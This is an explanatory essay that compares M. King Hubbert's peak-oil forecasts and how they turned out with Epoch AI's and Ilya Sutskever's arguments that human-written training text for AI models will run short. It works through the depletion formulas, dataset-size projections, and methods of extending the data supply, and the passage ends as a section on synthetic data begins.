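# Hubbert's peak oil curve in arguments about the limits to AI growth

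## Hubbert's depletion curve and how its oil forecasts turned out

A Hubbert curve is a bell-shaped graph of a finite resource's yearly output. The area under the curve equals the total amount people will ever extract. It is named after M. King Hubbert, an American geologist at Shell who forecast in 1956 when oil production in the United States would peak. The idea that oil production rises to a peak and then declines later became known as peak oil.

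Two arguments about the limits to AI growth use Hubbert's reasoning. The first is about text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers measure the collection in tokens, the units of text that a model reads (each about 0.8 of an English word), and the work in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. More compute generally requires more tokens, but people have written only a limited amount of text. The research institute Epoch AI has forecast when developers will use up the public supply, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of "peak data". The second argument is that AI systems that sped up research and the economy would still need electricity and materials, so physical limits should stop very fast growth. Both arguments are modeled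 on oil, and the oil forecasts now have a seventy-year record.

### The 1956 method

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, a paper for a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute, Hubbert (1956) argued that the supply of fossil fuels is in effect fixed, because they took about 500 million years to form and the amount added in the next few thousand will be negligible. Output, meanwhile, had been growing exponentially. US crude production rose by 7.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten doublings from the 1903 level of about 100 million barrels would have brought annual production to some 100 billion. Exponential growth also makes it hard to see how little time remains. Of all the oil the United States had produced by the end of 1955, the first half took 80 years to extract and the second half took 16.

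Hubbert used two premises to work out when the growth would stop. The first is that output of a finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, after passing through "one or several maxima". The second is that on a graph of yearly output (P) against time, the area under the curve up to any date equals cumulative production (Q) by that date, so P = dQ/dt. The area under the whole curve is therefore the ultimate recovery (Q∞), the total amount of the resource that people will ever extract.

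These premises do not determine the curve's shape, since many curves start and end at zero and enclose the same area. Hubbert drew his by hand. He plotted past output, took an estimate of ultimate recovery (Q∞), and extended the curve to use up the remaining area, leaving room for a long decline because old fields empty slowly. Each grid rectangle on the US graph stood for 25 billion barrels, so an ultimate recovery of 150 billion allowed six rectangles under the curve. Past production had filled a little more than two. Output was still rising, so the peak was yet to come, but with fewer than four rectangles left it could not be far off.

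Hubbert derived the 150 billion barrels from an estimate by Lewis Weeks of Standard Oil of New Jersey, who had put the total for the US land area at 110 billion. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion, partly because recovery had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. With that total, his curve peaked in about 1965. He then tested a total of 200 billion, in case the estimate was too low. The extra 50 billion barrels, equal to eight East Texas oil fields, delayed the peak only until about 1970.

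For the world, Hubbert assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and got a peak around the year 2000. To get that date, he also had to assume that output would top out at two and a half times its 1956 rate. A higher maximum would have meant an earlier peak.

### The logistic formula

Later accounts often attach an equation to the 1956 forecast. *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil*, for instance, treats the original curves as logistic curves, which are symmetric about their peak. They were not. Richard Duncan pointed out in Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert’s graphical-heuristic method (1956)* that the US curve in the paper is lopsided. The formula belongs to Hubbert's later work. A long paper of 1982 derives it, according to Kenneth Deffeyes, a former colleague of Hubbert at Shell, in Oil & Gas Journal's *World's oil production peak reckoned in near future* (2002). Pierre Verhulst had proposed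 the same equation in 1838 for populations that grow towards a ceiling:

P = kQ(1 − Q/Q∞)

Output is proportional to Q because past production is a rough measure of the industry's size. The bracket is the fraction of Q∞ still in the ground. At the start it is close to 1, and output grows at the rate k. As oil is extracted, the bracket shrinks and limits output. The right-hand side is a parabola in Q that equals zero at Q = 0 and Q = Q∞, so output peaks at kQ∞/4, when half of Q∞ has been produced.

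Hubbert's own figures are enough to work an example. By January 1956 the United States had produced 52.5 billion barrels, 2.42 billion of them in 1955. If Q∞ is 150 billion, then k = 2.42 / (52.5 × 0.65) ≈ 0.071. The time until Q reaches half of Q∞ is

t = (1/k) × ln((Q∞ − Q)/Q) = ln(97.5/52.5) / 0.071 ≈ 8.7 years,

which puts the peak near 1965. The same steps for larger stocks give:

| Q∞ (billion barrels) | k | Peak year | Output at peak (billion barrels a year) |
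|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.071 | about 1965 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 0.0625 | about 1972 | 3.1 |
| 300 | 0.056 | about 1984 | 4.2 |
| 590 | 0.051 | about 2002 | 7.5 |

A stock one third larger adds about eight years, and one nearly four times as large adds only 37, because output keeps growing and uses up the extra oil faster. This is the most persuasive part of Hubbert's case, and it explains why he could be fairly relaxed about errors in the estimate of the stock.

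In the last two rows, the 300 billion is a figure that the US Department of the Interior considered reasonable in 1956 (Deming, 2023, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*), and the 590 billion is the upper estimate of the US Geological Survey under Vincent McKelvey. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* covers McKelvey's long and bitter quarrel with Hubbert.

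### The record since 1956

US oil output peaked in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels. Hubbert's higher curve had the right year but a somewhat low peak of 3 billion barrels, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. Production then fell for 38 years, to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. Admirers called Hubbert a prophet, and the Carter administration built its energy policy on the expectation that oil was running out.

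US output then began to rise again, reaching 4.0 billion barrels in 2018, above the 1970 peak, and 4.5 billion in 2019. Deming calculates that the 2019 figure was more than 13 times the amount on Hubbert's 150-billion-barrel curve for that year, and more than six times the amount on his 200-billion-barrel curve. The latest annual figure from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, is 4.96 billion barrels for 2025. The agency's October *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts a further rise in 2026, from 13.7 to 13.9 million barrels a day. Cumulative US production was 239 billion barrels at the end of 2021 and about 258 billion four years later, far more than the larger of Hubbert's two totals.

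The world forecast did worse. Hubbert assumed a maximum of about 12.5 billion barrels a year. According to *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil*, world output passed that level in 1966, and cumulative production passed 1,250 billion barrels in 2011. (These figures include natural gas liquids, which Hubbert left out, so the dates for crude alone would be a little later.) According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*, the world produced 85.8 million barrels of crude and condensate a day in 2025. That is about 31 billion barrels over the year, two and a half times the peak Hubbert expected.

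Revised forecasts were not much more accurate. Hubbert later moved the world peak to about 1995, with a total of 2,000 billion barrels. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère expected the peak shortly after 2000. In the 2002 Oil & Gas Journal article, Deffeyes tried to avoid guessing Q∞. Dividing the logistic formula by Q gives P/Q = k − (k/Q∞)Q, so a graph of P/Q against Q is a straight line that meets the horizontal axis at Q∞. US data from 1958 onward lay reasonably close to such a line and implied a total of 220 billion barrels, which the country has since passed. World data implied a peak in 2004 or 2005.

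A curve's close fit to past oil production is poor evidence that its estimate of total recoverable oil is right. *A critique of Hubbert's model* fitted a logistic curve to world data up to 2016, and the fit looked very good. The curve implied an ultimate recovery of about 1,920 billion barrels and a peak in 2001, but past production and proven reserves already added up to more than 3,100 billion barrels.

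World output fell in 2026 because of war, not depletion. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the war between Iran, the United States and Israel forced Gulf producers to shut in wells, cutting output by as much as 10.9 million barrels a day in May, the EIA estimates. By October the International Energy Agency, which uses a broader measure of oil than the Energy Institute's crude series, put world supply at 105.4 million barrels a day. That was 2.9 million below a year earlier but 5.3 million above August, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). The oil stayed in the ground, and producers are now bringing it back. On a production graph alone, the dip could be mistaken for the start of a decline.

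### What shale drilling did to the forecast

American oil production rose again because companies learned to extract oil from shale and similar rocks, whose pores are so poorly connected that oil barely flows to an ordinary well. They turn the drill sideways, so that the well runs a long way through the layer, and crack the rock with high-pressure fluid (hydraulic fracturing). The EIA, in *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026), dates the end of the long decline to 2008 and credits shale for the reversal.

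The new methods increased Q∞ after the first peak had passed. Hubbert gave an example in his 1956 paper. Oil output in Illinois rose after 1905, when geologists searched by looking at surface rocks. Glacial debris covers most of the state, so within about five years they had found most of what this method could find, and production declined for 25 years. In 1937 companies began to explore with the seismograph, which maps buried rock with sound waves. A second peak followed in 1940, about four times as high as the first, so a single bell curve fitted to Illinois production in 1930 would have missed most of the oil.

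Hubbert recognized that Illinois had gone through two production cycles, and he predicted a third from deeper rocks that nobody had yet explored. But he drew only one peak for the United States as a whole. Ohio seemed to support the single-peak curve, because its output had peaked about 1896 and declined slowly ever since. Ohio's output has since risen again, as Illinois's did, and in 2019 it was more than 27 million barrels, higher than in the 1890s.

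Deming concludes that events have "effectively falsified" the theory and that it was unsound from the beginning. If a production curve can have several peaks, no one can tell from the first peak whether another will follow, and a forecast from a single curve has almost no value. Deming also attacks Hubbert's politics in the 1930s, which don't affect whether the forecast was right.

Hubbert's defenders usually argue that he was forecasting something narrower. An article in AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, notes that the forecast assumed the technology of its day and left out Alaska, which later became a major producer. Hubbert's 1956 paper supports this reading, since it states that the reserve figures covered oil "capable of being extracted by present techniques", about a third of what lay underground.

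The defence works for the first peak but not for the decades that followed. Hubbert named 1970 fourteen years ahead, as the later of two likely dates, and many people in the industry thought he was badly wrong. He expected better techniques to soften the decline after the peak, but did not mention a second, higher peak. Also, if Q∞ means only the oil that present methods can reach, it is no longer all the oil that people will ever extract, so the area under the curve no longer limits future output. The calculation then dates the end of one cycle of technology, which is useful to know but much weaker than a law of depletion.

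It is harder to say how much credit the 1970 forecast deserves. Hubbert's critics favoured a total of 300 billion barrels, which has proved more accurate than his own estimate, but putting that total into the logistic formula gives a peak in about 1984. His forecast was therefore closer to the actual date even though it used a less accurate total. He may have correctly measured the first cycle of US production, or two errors may have cancelled out. One successful date is not enough to tell which, and the world forecasts, which used the same method, missed badly.

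Hubbert's two premises still hold, but they are nearly true by definition. The forecasts depended on the estimate of Q∞ and the assumption of a single peak, and both were wrong.

### Peaks from scarcity and peaks from falling demand

A production curve can also follow Hubbert's shape for reasons other than depletion. Pennsylvania's output of anthracite, a hard coal, rose and fell in a nearly symmetric bell curve, though plenty of anthracite remains. Production fell because customers wanted less of it, according to a 1998 paper by McCabe that Deming cites. McCabe argued that demand shapes such curves as much as supply does.

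A graph of output looks the same whether a resource is becoming scarce or demand for it is falling, but the price can help distinguish the two. Buyers bid up the price of a scarce resource, whereas falling demand tends to weaken the price and lead producers to leave the rest in the ground. Hubbert's method doesn't include prices. Deffeyes acknowledged that most economists distrust the method for this reason, and replied that high prices can only speed up the movement along the curve. That reply is hard to reconcile with shale, where new drilling methods changed the curve itself.

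Hubbert expected energy use to keep rising as oil declined. In his 1956 paper, he estimated that uranium-bearing rocks within reach of American mines held probably several hundred times the energy of all the country's fossil fuels, and he charted nuclear power growing at about 10 percent a year. He thought the world was entering an era that would use at least ten times as much energy as fossil fuels had made possible. His nuclear forecast has not come true so far. In 2025, nuclear power supplied about 5 percent of the world's energy and oil supplied a third, according to the Energy Institute.

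## Forecasts that human text for training will run out

Epoch AI's forecast for text is the closest thing in AI to Hubbert's 1956 paper. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much usable human text the public web holds, projected how much the largest training runs would need, and calculated when demand would reach supply. Their central estimate, revised in 2024, is 2028. They think developers will probably get around the shortage with synthetic data (text produced by AI models), other kinds of data and more efficient training, so they do not expect AI to stall then.

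### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the public web from three quantities. Google's index, their proxy for the public web, holds about 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive that most open training sets draw on, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's simulation, which draws each quantity from a range, gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The interval is wide mainly because Google's index could hold anything from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages.

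As a check, the paper also estimates the amount of text from the people who write it. By this method, internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion across all years. That total is an upper bound because it includes closed platforms that search engines cannot reach.

Adjusting the 510 trillion tokens for quality and repetition gives the effective stock. Filtering experiments suggested that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to train on. But a model can learn more from a second or third pass through the same text, and the paper estimates that repeat passes can multiply the text's value by up to five. If a fifth of the web is usable and repetition triples its value, the effective stock is 510 × 0.2 × 3 = 306 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The distinct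 text behind that figure amounts to only about 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

### When one training run would need all of it

In about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, dataset sizes grew 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues extended that trend from the largest datasets of the time, about 10 trillion tokens. But a developer has no use for more text without the compute to process it, so they made a second projection from compute. Training a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. An earlier result, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is that a given amount of compute produces the best model when D is about 20 times N. Substituting N = D/20 gives

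D = √(20C/6).

The text required grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute calls for only twice the text. The forecast weights the two projections equally. The median crossing comes in 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. In 2028 the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the formula then gives D = √(1.67 × 10²⁹) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 410 trillion tokens. This is a little above the 300 trillion of 2024, and the model includes web growth of up to 10 percent a year. The run would be about 2,400 times as large as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

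A simpler calculation comes close to the same date. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. At 2.4-fold growth, the time to reach a stock S (in trillions of tokens) is ln(S/15)/ln 2.4 years:

| Effective stock (trillion tokens) | Years after April 2024 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | mid-2026 |
| 300 | 3.4 | late 2027 |
| 600 | 4.2 | mid-2028 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | early 2029 |
| 3,000 | 6.0 | spring 2030 |

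Doubling the stock of text delays exhaustion by about 0.8 years, and a tenfold stock delays it by 2.6. Hubbert's forecast was also insensitive to the size of the stock, but less so, because US oil output was growing by about 7 percent a year and datasets were growing by 140 percent. Even a large error in the estimated size of the web therefore changes the date little. The growth rate matters more. The data are also consistent with growth of 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in 4.8 years.

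Overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, brings the date forward. Developers often do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of users. If they use five times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute uses √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much text, equivalent to about eleven months of growth. Epoch AI puts the crossing in 2027 for fivefold overtraining and in 2025 for hundredfold overtraining. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was overtrained about tenfold.

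### Why this is not a Hubbert curve

A refinery can use a barrel of oil only once, so yearly output has to add up to the ultimate recovery. Training a model on text, by contrast, does not use it up, so the next developer can use all of it.

The total amount of text used to train models is a poor measure of how much remains. In Epoch AI's list of notable language models, the training datasets of those released between January 2024 and August 2025 add up to about 430 trillion tokens, even without one doubtful entry. That is more than the whole effective stock of text. If training used up text the way burning uses up oil, the stock would have run out before the end of 2025. No developer ran short, because they were largely training on the same web pages.

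The forecast compares the stock of human text with the amount used in a single training run. When the two are equal, dataset size stops growing, but nothing in the calculation makes it fall. A developer in 2035 could still train on everything that was available in 2028, plus whatever people had written since. The logistic formula from the oil literature could therefore apply here only to the size of the largest dataset, which would rise along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, and not to a yearly output that declines to zero.

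The plateau could still matter a great deal, because a fixed supply of text is an obstacle if better models need more of it. "Running out" is a poor name for this obstacle, since no one is using the text up.

### The forecast has already moved once

The 2022 version of the paper predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. Epoch AI attributes the later date to two findings. The first version had assumed that good training data was about half scraped web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, which gave a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Experiments with training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

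The estimate of the usable stock of text rose thirtyfold in two years, from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens. If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, that increase should delay the point at which they exhaust the stock by 3.9 years, and the forecast date moved from 2024 to 2028. Better methods had enlarged the usable stock, much as shale drilling enlarged the recoverable oil. The first estimate was badly wrong, yet revising it moved the date by only four years, and both facts bear on how much to trust the 2028 forecast.

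The older number still appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which states that the public internet holds about 10¹³ tokens of high-quality text and that models are already training on datasets close to this limit. The report gives no derivation, but 10¹³ is 10 trillion, the same as Epoch AI's 2022 estimate. The figure most likely reflects the earlier, narrower idea of quality and leaves out repeat passes. It cannot be a limit on how much text developers find useful, because Meta had exceeded it by half in April 2024. Most of the thirtyfold gap between 10 trillion and 300 trillion comes from different definitions rather than disagreement about the size of the web.

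### What developers have disclosed since

The trend held almost exactly for a year. At 2.4-fold annual growth, 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 would become 36 trillion in April 2025, and that month Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion. At the same rate, the figure would reach about 100 trillion by June 2026 and 150 trillion by December.

The text datasets disclosed in 2026 are far below that. The Decoder reports 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and 32 trillion for the smaller V4-Flash. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a main pretraining run of 30 trillion tokens, all of human origin, and another 3.55 trillion in later phases. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion, but according to VentureBeat more than 8 trillion of those were synthetic, which leaves at most 9 trillion tokens of human text. The only disclosure on the trend line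 is from the Chinese developer MiniMax, which announced with its M3 model that it could now scale its training data to on the order of 100 trillion tokens. Much of that data is text interleaved with images, and MiniMax did not say how much is text.

Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion training tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, against 23 trillion for the smaller model released on the same day. The 150 trillion figure is weak evidence of how much text the model was trained on, because OpenAI has not published the number and it may have been back-calculated from training compute. The model uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, and 6 × 5.1 billion × 150 trillion comes to 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 4.9 × 10²⁴ listed in the same row.

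These developers probably have not hit the limit early, since both companies trained on far more text than was optimal for their compute, and neither was short of text for the compute it had. DeepSeek's V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token, so training it on 33 trillion tokens would have taken about 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula recommends fewer than 6 trillion tokens for that much compute, but it was made for models that use all their parameters on every token. For models like V4-Pro, which use only some of them, Microsoft AI puts the best ratio at around 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. That still comes to only about 16 trillion tokens for a run of this size.

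Microsoft AI found that larger models scale worse on repetitive datasets because they exhaust the new information earlier. Once a model has absorbed the unique content, additional tokens "provide little benefit". The company removes near-duplicates at several stages, and also removes some pages that make the same point, even when different people wrote them independently. If this finding holds for the largest models, estimates of the effective stock that count several passes through the same text may be too high.

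OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have the largest training runs, do not publish their dataset sizes. The 2028 date applies to those runs, so outsiders may never be able to check it properly, whereas oil forecasters had production statistics.

### Sutskever's "peak data"

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever said in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that the field had reached peak data. According to the extract in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and argued that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, while data does not, because "we have but one internet". He concluded that pretraining as people knew it would end.

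Sutskever was not predicting the end of AI progress. According to a news report reproduced by Low (2024), he thought existing data could still take AI further. Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reports that he used a comparison with evolutionary biology to suggest that the field might discover a different way to scale.

The talk came during a dispute over scaling. A month earlier, Sutskever had told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His view carried weight because few people had done more to promote scaling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to wider speculation about a slowdown by posting that there was no wall. Then in February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, and both sides found support in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the model's technical improvements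 were in line with scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, but that OpenAI discontinued it anyway. The improvements were apparently not worth the price.

Much of the dispute came from treating three claims as one: that the supply of human text has stopped growing, that pretraining no longer yields gains, and that AI progress is about to stop. Some of these claims have held up much better than others.

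People keep writing, so Sutskever's premise that human text has stopped growing is literally false, but it is close to true relative to compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fourfold a year over the past decade. By the square-root formula, the text needed should then double every year, while Villalobos and colleagues expect the web to grow by at most 10 percent a year. Some of the new text also isn't written by humans. DeepSeek filtered mass-generated pages out of its web data, and Microsoft AI tried to remove AI-written content from all its sources.

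The best public evidence that pretraining still yields gains comes from the test scores of base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. DeepSeek compared V4-Pro's base model with that of V3.2, which descends from V3, a model pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. The new model scored higher on all twelve tests of world knowledge, rising from 28.3 to 55.2 percent on a set of short factual questions and from 65.5 to 73.5 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test. In code and mathematics, it scored higher on four tests and lower on two. V4-Flash is stronger evidence, because it activates only 13 billion parameters per token against 37 billion for V3.2. By the 6ND rule, its pretraining took less compute than V3's, yet its base model beat V3.2's on eleven of the twelve knowledge tests.

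Other laboratories have reported similar progress. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited better pretraining for part of Gemini 3's improvement in November 2025, and said the jump from the previous version was as large as any the team had seen. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company said its new design and training recipe yielded about 2.5 times as much improvement per unit of compute as its predecessor's. These developers are praising their own products, but DeepSeek's base-model scores would be hard to explain if pretraining had stopped working in 2024.

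They do not show that pretraining can keep improving with no new text. DeepSeek roughly doubled its training tokens between V3 and V4. A developer with a fixed stock of text could still make its model larger, and Epoch AI estimates that this would be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. If compute grows fourfold a year, an increase of that size takes a little over three years. On that estimate, if training datasets reached the size of the available stock in 2028, pretraining would slow gradually into the early 2030s.

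The prediction that AI progress is about to stop has so far been wrong. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and according to Epoch AI its best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, three months before Sutskever's talk. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 and putting it ahead of the trend.

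The index is weak evidence about pretraining, however, because it scores finished models. September 2024 was also when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on tasks and receives rewards for good results, so it needs problems with checkable answers more than it needs new prose. This stage can add a lot to a model's abilities. Microsoft AI's model was pretrained without synthetic text and given no examples of reasoning by other models, and after thousands of steps of reinforcement learning it scored 97 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Sutskever's argument allowed for this kind of progress, so a rising index is not evidence against his view of pretraining.

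His own position has changed little. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, but with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI by itself. The AI100 report, published in November 2026 by Stanford University's long-running study of artificial intelligence, also describes scaling as reaching limits. Genewein and colleagues are less sure. They think training on data that models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world may get developers past a shortage "relatively smoothly", but they consider it possible that current methods will reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

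## Ways of extending the supply of training data

Developers who run short of public human text can get more out of the text they already have, obtain text that is not on the public web, or have models write more. These methods can be compared by how long they delay the crossing, the point at which training datasets become as large as the stock of available text. At the past growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, a stock five times as large delays the crossing by 1.8 years. If datasets grow more slowly, as the 2026 disclosures suggest, the delay is longer.

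### Training on the same text again

Most early large language models made a single pass through their training data. To find out what repetition costs, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. One model made four passes through 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an equally large model that made one pass through 178 billion. From all the runs they derived a formula for the amount of fresh text (D′) that U tokens are worth after R extra passes:

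D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

Four passes over the same text (R = 3) are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16 times as much. Epoch AI based its allowance for repeat passes on this work but set a lower cap because the last gains take so much compute. The 2028 date therefore already accounts for ordinary reuse.

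Later experiments found that extra passes over the data can harm a model, whereas in this formula they are useless at worst. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 150-million-parameter model for 100 passes on 75 million tokens, a fortieth of the recommended amount. Loss fell until the 16th pass and rose from then on, because the model was memorizing its training text (overfitting).

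Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and added a penalty for overfitting to the usual scaling law. In its simplest version the penalty is

P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to the data. Each extra pass does more damage when the model is large for the amount of text. They then trained the models that the competing formulas recommend. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 formula calls for 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new one for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model predicted unseen text better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7 against 19.3.

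Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, seem to contradict this. They found that larger models benefit from slightly more passes over the same data, and that about five passes worked best for mathematics and fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. But they repeated only one specialist collection at a time, filled the rest of the run with fresh web text, and increased the total amount of text in proportion to the model's size. Their result is useful to a developer who is short of good mathematical text. A developer who had already used the whole public web would have no fresh text to add, so the findings of Lovelace and colleagues would be the better guide.

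The largest gains come from using compute for something other than more passes over the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how good a model they could get from 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. They raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so makes memorizing harder, to about 30 times its usual value in the largest models. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Five combined models of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raises that multiple to 5.17. In a separate test on mathematics, eight combined models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three benchmarks, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion averaged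 39.2 percent.

Chen and colleagues tried varying the text between passes over the training data. They swapped a few tokens at random, reversed some sequences, and sometimes trained the model to predict a token further ahead. The lowest loss fell from 4.015 to 3.805.

The baseline in Kim and colleagues' study already includes repeated passes over the same text, so their gain would come largely on top of Epoch AI's allowance for repetition. A further fivefold gain would move the date when demand for training text meets supply from 2028 to about 2030. No one knows whether the gain would hold at full scale. It held in tests of up to 1.6 billion tokens, but the public web contains tens of thousands of times more good text.

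Extending the supply of training data is comparable to using better methods to recover more oil from old fields. Hubbert's reserve figures covered about a third of the oil underground, so better recovery could at most have tripled the yield of the fields he knew. No one has worked out a comparable limit for text.

### Private and undigitized data

*Is AI About to Run Out of Data?* (Ferguson and Levin, 2024) compares data to fossil fuel, as Sutskever does, but argues that the shortage will correct itself. Before the 1973 oil embargo, prices were low and only the easy oil was worth extracting. Higher prices later paid for deep wells and shale. Ferguson and Levin argue that data also varies in how much it costs to extract and refine, and that only cheap data is running out, since AI earned too little to justify using more expensive sources until ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

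Very large reserves of potential training data may remain untapped. By some estimates, search engines cannot reach between 96 and 99.8 percent of online data, and the unreachable portion includes company databases, medical records and paywalled articles. About 90 percent of the collections of the Smithsonian and the UK National Archives had not been digitized. Other information, such as the hand movements of surgeons, is not recorded at all.

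The argument is right about incentives, but Villalobos and colleagues had already estimated that text from closed platforms and messaging apps would delay the point at which demand for training data catches up with supply by only about a year and a half. Closed platforms such as Facebook hold on the order of one quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), and messaging apps hold about as much again. Adding both to a generous estimate of the public web gives three quadrillion. Even the estimated delay is probably too optimistic, because training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, the text is likely to be of lower quality than web pages, and the data is divided among rival companies, so no single training run could use all of it.

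Ferguson and Levin's percentages look much larger because they count data of every kind, most of which isn't prose. If all of it were usable text, and the public web's 510 trillion tokens were only 0.2 percent of the total, the stock would be 500 times as large. At 2.4-fold annual growth, the delay would be about seven years. With the 96 percent figure, it would be under four.

Paying people to write is even slower. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is about 88 trillion tokens. If all of them were good enough to use for three passes, a year's work would postpone the crossing by roughly nine months.

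AI companies and investors are putting money into training data. According to Ferguson and Levin, OpenAI had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on data licences by mid-2024, including deals with Shutterstock and the Associated Press. Yao (2026) gives more recent figures in *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("The contest between large models enters its second half"), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Snorkel AI, which sells finished training datasets, reached a valuation of more than $3.5 billion, triple that of a year earlier, after its revenue grew 18-fold. Mecka AI, which pays people to record everyday movements for training humanoid robots, raised $60 million.

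But these companies sell scarce expertise and very little bulk text. Yao describes a project in which Snorkel AI and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center built a model to find patients with a certain type of cancer, using eight rules written by specialists and 3,200 records that experts labelled by hand. Such data can be worth a great deal per word without helping to supply a pretraining run that needs hundreds of trillions of tokens. High oil prices, by contrast, brought more of the same commodity to market, because refineries can use shale oil much like any other oil.

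The shortage of Chinese text is a good test of whether demand opens closed sources. Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content and English nearly half, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If Chinese pages are of average length, that is about 7 trillion tokens before any filtering, a fifth of what Alibaba used for Qwen3 in all languages. Much more Chinese text sits on WeChat and Douyin, but their owners, Tencent and ByteDance, don't share it with outside developers. Both companies build AI models themselves, so they have more reason to keep the data as it becomes more valuable. Chinese publishers have begun to add bans on AI training. In June 2026 the government introduced a plan for national datasets by 2028, covering fields such as manufacturing, health care and finance. So far, the rising value of data has closed some sources as well as opening others, which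 Ferguson and Levin's argument doesn't account for.

### Synthetic data

Text written by models is plentiful. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Such text extends the supply of training data only if a model can learn something from it.

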